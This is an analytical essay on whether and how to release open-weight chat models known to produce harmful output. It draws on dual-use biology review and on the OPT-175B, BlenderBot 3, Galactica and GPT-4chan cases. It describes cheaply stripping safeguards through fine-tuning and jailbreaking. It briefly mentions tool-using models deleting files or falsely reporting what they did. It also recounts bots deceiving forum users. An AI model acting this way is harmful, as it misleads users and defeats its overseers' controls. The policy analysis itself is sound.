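# Publication norms for releasing model weights known to produce harmful output

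## Model weights, chat models and dual-use research

Publication norms are the rules and habits by which researchers decide what to make public. In artificial intelligence, much of the argument over these norms concerns model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Some developers let anyone download the weights of chat models (language models that converse with people), and some have done so knowing that the model produces abusive, dangerous or deceptive text. Biologists have argued since 2001 over a similar choice, whether to publish results that could help someone cause an epidemic.

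### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words and parts of words, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. During training, a program runs the calculation on an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The values of the weights determine how the finished model behaves, as explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

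A decoder is the code that turns a language model's word probabilities into text. It picks one token, adds it to the text so far and runs the calculation again. A decoder that always picks the most likely token tends to produce flat, repetitive prose, while one that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities produces livelier, less predictable text. The same weights can therefore produce quite different text depending on the decoder.

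The remaining requirement is hardware, so not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so a user needs eleven, or twelve to leave room for the longest conversations the model can handle. At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 a chip, twelve cost about $300,000, excluding servers and electricity. Storing each weight less precisely, in one byte, lowers the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. But an 8-billion-weight version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs on a personal computer, and people who can't buy chips can rent them by the hour.

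### Hosted and downloaded models

Most people use models that a company hosts. They type into a website, or their software sends a request through a programming interface (an API), and the model runs on the company's servers, where the weights stay. Users who download a model have the weights themselves and run them on a machine they choose.

According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the developer of a hosted model can still update the safety filters after launch, watch for patterns of misuse, cut off a user, or shut the model down. None of this works on a copy that someone else runs. A filter, for example, is a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what looks harmful. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight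 AI Model Risk Management*, think this is worth doing, but they add that a user with the weights can trivially switch it off.

Casper and colleagues also compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has since been downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it.

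Hosting a model gives the developer a chance to respond once something has gone wrong, but it does not guarantee safety. Users of hosted models also get around safeguards, by wording a request cleverly ("jailbreaking") or by using a customisation service that the company itself sells, as NTIA points out. A company that sees every request may still know little about what its customers do with the answers.

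Some users have good reasons to want a model that nobody else can monitor. A hospital or a bank, for example, may need to keep its records on its own premises, which a downloaded model allows. But a developer can't offer them this privacy without also giving it to people who abuse the model.

### Fine-tuning and refusal training

Training on a general body of text produces a model that continues documents. Developers turn it into one that answers questions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as several thousand examples of good replies. Other people can fine-tune the result again for their own purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples. Customising a model takes far less money, skill and computing power than training one from scratch,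 and NTIA expected that gap to widen.

Refusal training, usually a kind of fine-tuning, teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing what it knows. A model gains most of its knowledge in the first, long stage of training, and Casper and colleagues report that developers find such knowledge hard to remove afterwards. A model with good refusal training may decline to explain how to make a poison while the relevant chemistry remains in its weights.

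Once the weights are public, anyone with some skill and a modest budget can undo refusal training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. They hold that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make the job tedious. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person can strip a model's safeguards and share the copy with many others. They also describe how someone can weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning on ordinary data.

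Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which this withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Its effectiveness seems to depend on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues find that leaving out a whole scientific field can produce a lasting gap in what the model can do, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not give lasting protection. Cleaning the data is therefore unlikely to make an abusive chat model safe to release.

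### Why nobody can recall a release

Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, and most casual users who can't find a copy then give up. Determined users find one elsewhere, because every download is a complete, working copy. Some developers don't use a central site at all. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and which was designed so that no single party could control it.

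Correcting a model after its weights are public poses the same problem as withdrawing it. A company that hosts a model can quickly fix a fault for every user, but if the weights are public, the fix reaches only those who install it. Products that other firms have built on the old version keep its flaws until those firms update them.

So the choice is lopsided. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional: a developer can open a closed model next year, and can't close an open one. Someone unsure of the risk has a reason to wait, since waiting keeps both options alive. How strong a reason depends on what the delay costs the people who would have used the model well, and on whether comparable weights are already public. (Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, on Bengio and colleagues' estimate.)

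### Four acts that people confuse

Someone who "put out" a harmful model may have trained it, published a paper about it, released its weights, or deployed it among people. A developer can do some of these things without the others.

Training a model produces a file of weights, which the developer stores on its own disks. The weights pose little risk to outsiders unless someone steals or leaks them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft.

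Publishing a paper spreads a description of the method and the findings. Google's researchers described Flamingo, a model that answers questions about pictures, in a 2022 paper, but the company never let the public use it. Although readers learned how the model worked and how well it scored, they would have had to build it themselves to have one.

An open-weight release lets anyone download a model's weights, run the model and change it. It usually falls short of what programmers mean by "open source" because most developers withhold the training data and training code, which recipients would need to reproduce the model.

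Deployment means putting a model's output in front of people, for example through a chat service or an automated account on a discussion forum. Anthropic deploys its Claude models to the public without releasing their weights, while released weights can stay on a website for months without anyone running them. Solaiman and colleagues stress this difference between making a model available and making it usable, and they observe that the effect of machine-written disinformation is limited by its distribution.

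Different people may perform these acts. For example, a firm might train a model and release its weights, a hobbyist might fine-tune it to produce more harmful output, and a stranger in another country might deploy it on a forum. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who should answer for the harm. But an objection to the stranger's conduct does not necessarily apply to the firm's, and the firm's release of the weights needs a separate defence from its paper.

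### Dual-use research and its path to a journal

Biologists call research dual-use when it is meant to do good but could also do harm. In *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, the World Health Organization (WHO) includes both deliberate misuse and unintended harm. Taken literally, this definition covers much of microbiology, so governments have focused on a narrower class called dual-use research of concern, which is life-sciences research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm.

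Dual-use research overlaps with gain-of-function research, which consists of experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. In this debate, the term mostly refers to experiments that make organisms more dangerous. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report by Mary Van Beusekom for CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes scientists altering infectious agents so that they cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. They do this to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures.

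Where "dangerous" begins is a matter of definition, and the United States Government (2026) adopted a new one on 20 July 2026, in a policy that replaced its 2024 rules on dual-use research. Research with a biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it passes two tests. First, it must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
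- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- resisting treatment or escaping detection
- making the agent more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- creating or restoring an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the work must be capable of causing significant harm to society, which the policy says can include an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The ban does not cover work done purely on a computer unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the categories are broad enough to hold back research on real outbreaks.

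Under the same policy, a federally funded experiment goes through several reviews, any of which can stop it. Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work falls under the definition. If it might, the scientist and a review panel at their institution weigh the risks against the benefits. The funding agency then checks the application and passes possible cases to an independent national body, which has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. Dangerous work gets no federal money. If unexpected developments mean that a funded experiment may now meet the definition, the scientist must halt it at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report this can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

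Journals are the last checkpoint, and their obligations are weaker than those at earlier stages. Under the policy, editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual for such manuscripts. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many journals screen submissions for possible misuse, but they do so voluntarily and unevenly, with no international standard for weighing risk against benefit. Editors who met in September 2025 discussed author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating hard cases. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, they also worried about other routes to publication. An author rejected by one journal can try another or post the paper online. By then the researchers already know the result, so a rejection can only limit who else learns it.

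The earlier checks also have gaps, since they bind only institutions that take federal money for life-sciences research, and the government merely encourages others to follow them. But a biologist who wants to do a worrying experiment on a federal grant will normally have to persuade several people who don't stand to gain from it, while a model developer may not have to persuade anyone outside their own organization. A company that pays for the training, runs it on its own machines and uploads the weights itself acts as funder, laboratory and journal, so a few colleagues or one person may decide whether to release a model they know produces harmful output.

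## What it means that a model is known to produce harmful output

Whether it is wrong to release a model known to produce harmful output depends on the harm and on how the developer knows about it. When Meta released its language model OPT-175B in 2022, its researchers knew from their own published tests that the model was prone to abusive language. A company that releases a polite, careful model today knows that other people can remove its refusals and share the modified model. A critic could accuse both companies of releasing a model known to produce harmful output, but an objection to one release may not apply to the other.

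### Three kinds of harm

Some text harms the person who reads it. Insults, slurs and demeaning stereotypes do this, and so do confident falsehoods, since a reader who believes made-up medical advice may act on it.

Other text, such as instructions for making malware or a weapon, helps its reader harm someone else. A fraudster who asks for a convincing fake letter from a bank will be satisfied with a good one, and the victim may never learn that a model wrote it.

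A model can also do harm through its own actions. Developers increasingly connect models to tools for sending email or running programs, and a model with such tools might delete a user's files or give a false account of what it did. Researchers train some models to misbehave in this way to study the problem. Testers have to follow the model through a whole task to find this kind of harm, because single replies don't reveal it.

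The same words can do harm in more than one way. An insult from a model hurts a user who didn't ask for it, but a user who requests a thousand insults to post under someone's photograph is using the model to harass that person.

### Why an insult and a weapon recipe need different tests

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", limited it to true information, so it excludes much harmful output. An insult hurts whether or not it is true, and made-up medical advice is dangerous because it is false. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are an information hazard, but instructions with a wrong step may endanger the person following them more than anyone else.

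To measure abusive output, testers usually give a model the opening words of many texts, let it continue them, and have a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) score the results. Meta's researchers gave OPT-175B 10,000 openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. They wanted to know how often the model produced abusive text, which is what matters to someone using it for an ordinary purpose.

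Polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon would score well on this test. For weapons and hacking, Zhang describes three other methods: automated assessments, red-teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials, which compare how people do with and without the model. Frequency matters less here, because a patient user can ask again. If a model gives a complete and correct answer to 1% of requests, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and about 95% in 300. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which a novice may not be able to do. Even so, a 1% rate that might be tolerable for rude replies from a research chatbot would not be tolerable for working weapon instructions.

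A test that finds no harmful output is also weaker evidence that a model won't help with weapons than that it won't produce insults. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. An expert who fails to get help with weapons from a model may have asked in the wrong way.

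### Four ways of knowing

Some releasers have measured a model's harmful output by testing it before release. Others have foreseen it from the training data. Microsoft's researchers trained DialoGPT, a chat model from 2019, on Reddit discussions, so it was predictable that some of its replies would be offensive. A few releasers intend the output, as the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher did when he trained GPT-4chan on posts from an abusive message board. Some know only that other people can easily modify the model to produce harmful output.

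A researcher can intend a model to produce harmful output without intending harm. For example, they might train an abusive model in order to build a better filter.

Harm should sometimes count as known even when nobody has measured it. Otherwise, a developer could avoid blame by never testing, and developers who published bad scores would look worse than those who published nothing. Public test suites for unsafe chatbot replies have existed since 2021, so a developer who releases a chat model without running one has chosen not to find out whether it produces such replies.

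### OPT-175B, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta built OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, to replicate GPT-3, an OpenAI model that outsiders could use only through an API. *OPT* (2022) reported that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. In the paper's conversational safety tests, automatic tools flagged 57% of OPT-175B's replies to unsafe messages as unsafe, against 25% for BlenderBot 1, an older Meta chatbot fine-tuned on curated conversations.

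The researchers wrote that OPT-175B had "a high propensity to generate toxic language", even after fairly innocuous prompts, and suspected that the unmoderated social media posts in its training data were the cause. They knew of methods for reducing toxicity but chose not to use them because they wanted to replicate GPT-3. OPT-175B was also better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements, possibly because of the same posts, though the researchers thought that safety controls in OpenAI's API might explain part of the gap.

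Meta called the technology behind OPT-175B premature for commercial use and gave the full model only to researchers. By late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for access and 668 had received it, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022).

In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by fine-tuning OPT models (the smallest version came from a different model). *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the raw model, before any safeguards were added. The testing tools flagged 1.1% of the largest version's replies to safe messages and 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to provoke it. In a public demo, users flagged 0.16% of its messages as rude or inappropriate. A few days later, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) put the figure at 0.11%, based on feedback from a quarter of participants. Some messages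 were still offensive. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which the bot appeared to call Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich".

The demo figures are a poor measure of how often the weights alone produce harmful output. Many users never flag anything, and most don't try to provoke a chatbot. More importantly, the demo ran the model behind a separate safety classifier and a list of suspect keywords, and it changed the subject when either was triggered. For BlenderBot 2, Meta had trained the safety measures into the model itself. Shuster and colleagues preferred a separate classifier because their tests showed that it was safer and kept the conversation engaging. That makes sense for a hosted chatbot, but anyone who runs the model without the classifier gets its unfiltered output.

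Meta let anyone download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion weights but gave the largest only to approved applicants, reasoning that the potential for misuse grows with size. That is plausible for help with wrongdoing, but the reverse seems true for abuse, since the smallest version gave more unsafe replies than the largest in three of the four test settings.

Even a measured rate depends on how the testers ran the model. When the BlenderBot 3 team ran the same kind of safety test on OPT-175B, the tools flagged 39% of its replies to unsafe messages, compared with 57% in the earlier test. The rate fell to 28% when the team first showed the model some examples. The weights were the same, so the difference between the two teams' results must come from how they prompted the model and scored its replies.

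Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, was a model for scientific work trained on papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues' *Galactica* (2022) reported much lower toxicity than in other models. The model's weakness was that it produced false statements. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it chose the true answer 26% of the time, which the paper called low even though it beat OPT-175B's 21%. The model's documentation, which Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* reproduces, warned that the model often made things up and advised against using it in products without safeguards.

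Meta took down Galactica's public demo after three days, when users complained of output that sounded scientific but was wrong, and sometimes offensive. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, later told VentureBeat that the company did not want people to be "misled into using it". The weights stayed available, and Hugging Face's page for the largest version shows 701 downloads in a single month, long after the demo ended. Galactica had the best toxicity scores of Meta's three models, so those scores alone would not have predicted the complaints that closed the demo.

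### "Uncensored" variants and ordinary releases

People who remove a model's refusals and share the result usually call it "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026. Other people had made 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

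The makers of these variants intend the change and usually announce it in the model's name or description. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that 20 modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The journal published a two-page notice about the article in January 2026. The makers' goals for the output are less clear. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around uncensored models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud and malware. The other 75% could serve either good or bad ends.

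Unmodified models also differ widely in how often they produce harmful output. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports tests of five small open-weight models on the same 300 prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with two of them (0.67%), Google's Gemma 2 9B with 12%, and Mistral 7B with 91%.

Disclosure is just as uneven. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral offered a way to moderate users' inputs but no further testing of its models' capabilities. Meta's 2022 papers disclosed more than these later releases did, including pages of poor scores.

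The table sorts the releases by kind of harm and by how the releaser knows about it. It includes gpt-oss because, before releasing the model, OpenAI tested how much its biological knowledge might help someone cause harm.

| How the releaser knows | Harm to the reader | Help in harming others | Harmful conduct by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in tests | OPT-175B, BlenderBot 3, Galactica | gpt-oss | No example among these releases |
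| Foreseen from the training data | DialoGPT, OPT-175B | Models trained on virology or hacking texts | No example among these releases |
| Intended | GPT-4chan | "Uncensored" variants | Models trained to misbehave for research |
| Known to follow from easy modification | Nearly any capable open-weight model | Nearly any capable open-weight model | Nearly any open-weight model that can use tools |

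### If every open model counts as harmful

Rules about models "known to be harmful" are complicated by the fact that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), models that typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests complied with up to 95% after their safeguards were removed, and their knowledge remained intact.

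Developers can learn from these results that others can easily make a model harmful. If that counts as knowing the model is harmful, then everyone who releases a capable model releases a known harmful one, and a rule against doing so would ban capable open-weight models altogether. Some people may favour such a ban, but they should argue for it openly. The phrase "known to produce harmful output" is useful only if it applies to some open-weight releases and not others.

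One way to narrow the definition is to judge a model as its maker released it. This clearly separates a model with a rate of 0.67% from one with a rate of 91%. But it lets through a model that refuses harmful requests as released yet has a thorough knowledge of dangerous chemistry, which someone else can get it to reveal. The rates also depend on the form of the prompt. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 12% to 0.33% on one alternative version of the 300 prompts.

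A rule could instead cover only models whose makers intended the harmful output. It would cover GPT-4chan and the uncensored variants but not OPT-175B, whose makers tolerated the harmful output without intending it. It would also cover models that researchers have good reasons to train to misbehave, and a maker with bad reasons could claim to be one of those researchers.

Another possible dividing line is the effort a modification takes. A developer would be responsible for a modification that costs $200 but not for one that takes a team of specialists a year. However, only one person has to make the modification for others to use it. The effort required can also fall, so a developer might pass this test at release and fail it a few months later. 10a Labs found that people produced about 89 original uncensored models a month until a simpler tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a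 month afterwards.

The last option is to test the worst version of the model. The developer removes the safeguards, as a hostile user would, and checks whether the model could then give serious help with a grave harm such as a biological attack. This directly addresses the problem that users can modify the model, but it doesn't cover insults, falsehoods and petty fraud, and it relies on tests that can't show that a model is safe.

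For harm to readers, it seems right to judge the model as released. The people at risk are mostly ordinary users who use it unmodified, and someone who removes safeguards to get insults has chosen to receive them. For help with grave harm, the worst version that modification can produce matters more, because a person planning an attack has a strong reason to modify the model or find a copy that someone else has modified. For crimes such as fraud and harassment, a model may refuse to help as released, but nearly every capable open-weight model can help after modification. Calling a particular model "known harmful" on this ground is therefore very little use. It is more useful to ask how much its release adds to what criminals can already do.

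### Whether a warning is enough

Meta published warnings with all three of its 2022 models. Fortune reported that when BlenderBot 3's remarks drew criticism, Pineau pointed to the company's earlier statement that the bot could still be rude or offensive. The reasoning behind this kind of defence is presumably that a releaser owes people an honest account of the risks, and that adults who have that account can decide for themselves and are responsible for what they do next.

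According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor misuse after an open release. It encourages them to add safeguards before release, document the model clearly and tell downstream users about the risks.

A warning is useful to someone who wants to avoid the harm. A company thinking of building Galactica into a product could learn from the documentation that the model invents facts, then add checks or pick another model. Anyone considering OPT-175B for a customer-service bot could use its published scores in the same way.

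A warning that a model produces harmful output does not bind people who download it, so it does nothing to stop someone who wants that output. Visitors to the BlenderBot 3 demo had to be over 18, confirm that they understood it might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it. Meta could impose these conditions because it ran the website. Someone who downloads the weights of the smaller versions can offer the bot to people who haven't agreed to any conditions. A developer can add a licence, which has legal force, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

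The warning may also never reach the people who get hurt. Someone who receives model-written abuse on a forum hasn't read the model's documentation and had no say in whether to take the risk. People who repackage a model can leave the warning out. Worse, a frank warning can attract people who want to misuse the model, because a word like "uncensored" helps a fraudster find it even as it deters a cautious user.

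The fraudster is to blame for the fraud, but that doesn't cancel the releaser's duty to take reasonable precautions. Meta published a warning about OPT-175B and also screened the people who asked for it. The Hugging Face page for the version with 66 billion weights has a similar warning about bias and safety, but anyone can download the model there. A releaser should publish what they know, but when the likely victims are outsiders, the releaser also needs a reason to think that the release does enough good, or adds little enough harm, to be worth it.

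## GPT-4chan and the difference between releasing and deploying a model

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who explains new papers on YouTube, announced that he had trained a model, GPT-4chan, on posts from an abusive message board. He had then run bots that used it to write tens of thousands of posts on the same board, and he had put the weights online. His warning about the model was as frank as any of Meta's, but he published it after the bots had already posted. The objections to running the bots and to releasing the weights differ, and so does the evidence, though people often argued about the two as if they were one act.

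### How Kilcher built and ran the bots

4chan is a forum where people post anonymously. Its most popular board, /pol/ (short for "politically incorrect"), is notorious for racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published an archive of 134.5 million posts from the board, in 3.3 million threads from June 2016 to November 2019. They hoped it would help researchers study 4chan and its role on the wider web.

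Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, on this archive. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student in data science, told Vice that OpenAI's safeguards would have prevented him from building such a bot with GPT-3 (*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, 2022).

According to Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two periods of 24 hours, about a tenth of everything on the board. Kilcher routed them through a connection that made them appear to be in the Seychelles. Users noticed the many posts from there and started threads about who was behind them. Some suspected a government agent or a team, and some suspected a bot. Empty posts gave the bots away. Real users often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add a picture. After Kilcher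 took the bots down, users went on accusing one another of being bots.

He published his video on 3 June. He also released the weights, some test results, the code for running the model on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He withheld the code for the bots and asked researchers who wanted logs of the bots' conversations to contact him.

Yannic Kilcher warned in the model's documentation, *GPT-4chan*, that it would very likely produce hate speech. He strongly recommended against using it in the real world unless its behaviour was well understood and the user set strict limits on scope, impact and duration. Kilcher told Vice that he had limited the time and the number of posts himself.

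### Hugging Face changes its mind

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later said that the site's gating feature, which makes people accept conditions before they can download a model, wasn't ready at the time. He thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Kilcher and the company do not seem to have discussed the bots. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that if Kilcher had asked about them, the company would probably have tried to talk him out of using them.

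Delangue announced Hugging Face's first decision in *Decision to Post*, a thread KCramer had started on the model's page. After much internal debate, the company would keep the model available. He noted that Kilcher had clearly warned people about it and that the company had turned off the widget that let visitors try it on the page. He thought the field would benefit from seeing how a model trained on such data behaved and how it compared with others. He also thought it might help researchers analyse parts of the web that already end up in the training data of large models. He disapproved of the deployment, however, and in the same message called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate".

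Turning off the widget did little to reduce the main danger. As another user in the thread argued, someone with the weights can automate the process, as Kilcher had done, and produce far more text than someone typing prompts into a web page. Several users asked the company to take the weights down until the gate was ready. The company rushed out a first version of the gate on 7 June and soon blocked all downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to computer scientist Andrey Kurenkov's account of the affair in The Gradient (2022).

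Kilcher asked what he could do to get the model back. In ykilcher's *Conditions for availability*, a second thread on the site, he offered to accept warnings, registration, or a stronger gate that required applicants to describe their research. He disliked two conditions that others had proposed, a ban on all experiments with people and a definition of misuse based on the rules of whatever website the output appeared on. He said he would accept even these if Hugging Face made clear that they were its conditions and not his.

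A staff member replied that the company had weighed reproducibility and open research against the spread of racism, sexism and similar content "that directly hurts people". It had first tried to work with Kilcher on changes to the page, since that might have served both aims. When time ran out, the company gave priority to the concern about direct harm. It later made the block indefinite, saying that it appreciated the research interest but could not find a licence or access gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

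Taken literally, that reason would rule out almost every model on the site, because no licence or gate can ensure how people use a file once they have it. Hugging Face has not applied it that widely, and went on to host thousands of "uncensored" models, some of which people use for fraud. The reason makes more sense as part of the earlier weighing. If a model's ordinary output is abuse and its research value is modest, even a few careless or malicious recipients may be too many. But the company didn't say how many such recipients it would have tolerated, so the next person with an unpleasant model could not have learned much from the decision. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a 2023 study of sites that host other people's models, dates Hugging Face's content policy to August 2022, two months after the episode, and describes the company as having had almost no content rules before then.

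The block also came too late to withdraw the model, because other people had already made copies available elsewhere. Hugging Face could only tell Kilcher not to link to them from its site.

### What the public statement condemned

On 21 June the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July it had 360 signatories. They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau of Meta, Kurenkov, and both Papasavva and Zannettou, whose archive Kilcher had used.

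The signatories accepted that researchers might have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to recognise or understand online abuse. But they condemned Kilcher's decision to have the model post more than 30,000 imitations of hateful comments without identifying it as a bot, writing that this decision "does not meet any test of reasonableness". They took no position on whether he should have shared the weights. This is easy to miss because people use "release" for both sharing a model's weights and deploying it. In *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the case, Vee (2022) describes the statement as a censure of the model's release.

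The distinction matters for the signatories' own work. Two months later Meta, where Pineau worked, released BlenderBot 3 and let anyone download the smaller versions. That was consistent with the statement because visitors to Meta's demo, unlike the users of /pol/, had agreed to the risk of offensive replies.

Dustin Tran, a research scientist at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but objected to the statement. In remarks that appear in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he said that a letter condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and that there must be more civil and practical approaches. Vee worried that it was unclear who had given the signatories the authority to set rules for the "AI community" they spoke for. They mostly came from universities and large companies, while the community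 by then included thousands, perhaps millions, of amateurs using free tools.

Tran is right that the statement offered little practical help, because the signatories complained that the field lacked norms for developing and deploying language models but didn't propose any. The complaint about deception doesn't depend on new norms for AI, however, since researchers have long needed a good reason to experiment on people without telling them. Kilcher had no employer or funder overseeing the project, so there was no obvious body to complain to. Public criticism was one of the few sanctions left, though 360 signatures against one person was a heavy use of it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide who had been among the first to object, received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

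### Research on people who don't know they are in it

Oakden-Rayner argued that no human research ethics board would have approved the experiment. She said Kilcher had exposed forum users, many of them probably teenagers, to harmful content without their knowledge or consent, on a site with known risks of radicalisation. She saw nothing wrong, however, with training a model on 4chan posts and testing how it behaved.

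Kilcher answered that he wasn't an academic. "I'm a YouTuber and this is a prank and light-hearted trolling," he told Vice. No ethics board had authority over him, but boards ask for consent to protect the people in an experiment, and those people are no safer when the experimenter is an entertainer. The prank was also close to research. Kurenkov found messages on Kilcher's chat server showing that an early aim had been to write a paper on how the bots fared among real users, as a sort of Turing test (a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person).

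A later case shows that ethics boards are less strict than Oakden-Rayner assumed. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The university had approved the study and stood by its approval after the forum's users found out, although the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action. The university then announced an inquiry and said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing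 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

A university can approve a study that shows forum users undisclosed AI posts, but Kilcher's experiment would still have been much harder to approve. People on r/ChangeMyView had at least asked for someone to argue with them, while the bots on /pol/ produced slurs and conspiracy theories, and an ethics board would have wanted to know what anyone could learn from those posts.

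### "No actual harm"

Kilcher repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete example of harm. He thought the bots had changed nothing on a board where people expect bots and vile language, and he told Vice that nobody there "was even a bit hurt".

Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it before objecting. Others argued that such harm is hard to trace to a single cause. The researcher Anna Rogers compared it to passive smoking, where the damage builds up. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had amplified the board's opinions and might have pushed someone over the edge.

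Neither side offered any measurements. Kilcher was asking for evidence within days of the release, about anonymous readers whom nobody could follow up, so the lack of it is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed. But "might have" is also a weak basis for a claim of serious harm, and Kurenkov, one of the sterner critics, concluded only that Kilcher's actions were harmful "to some extent". Deceiving thousands of people without a good reason is objectionable in itself, so the case against the bots doesn't depend on finding a victim. Kilcher told everyone who downloaded the weights what they were getting, so the case against sharing them depends on what those people were likely to do with them.

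### "Nothing that other models couldn't do"

Kilcher also challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a harm that would be impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J "or a simple database of swear words", all of which were freely available. He added that the hard part of the engineering was the bot code, which he had not released. Most websites require logins that would have stopped his method from working, and even 4chan had blocked him. He told Vice that the model was also hard to aim at a target because it usually went off in odd directions.

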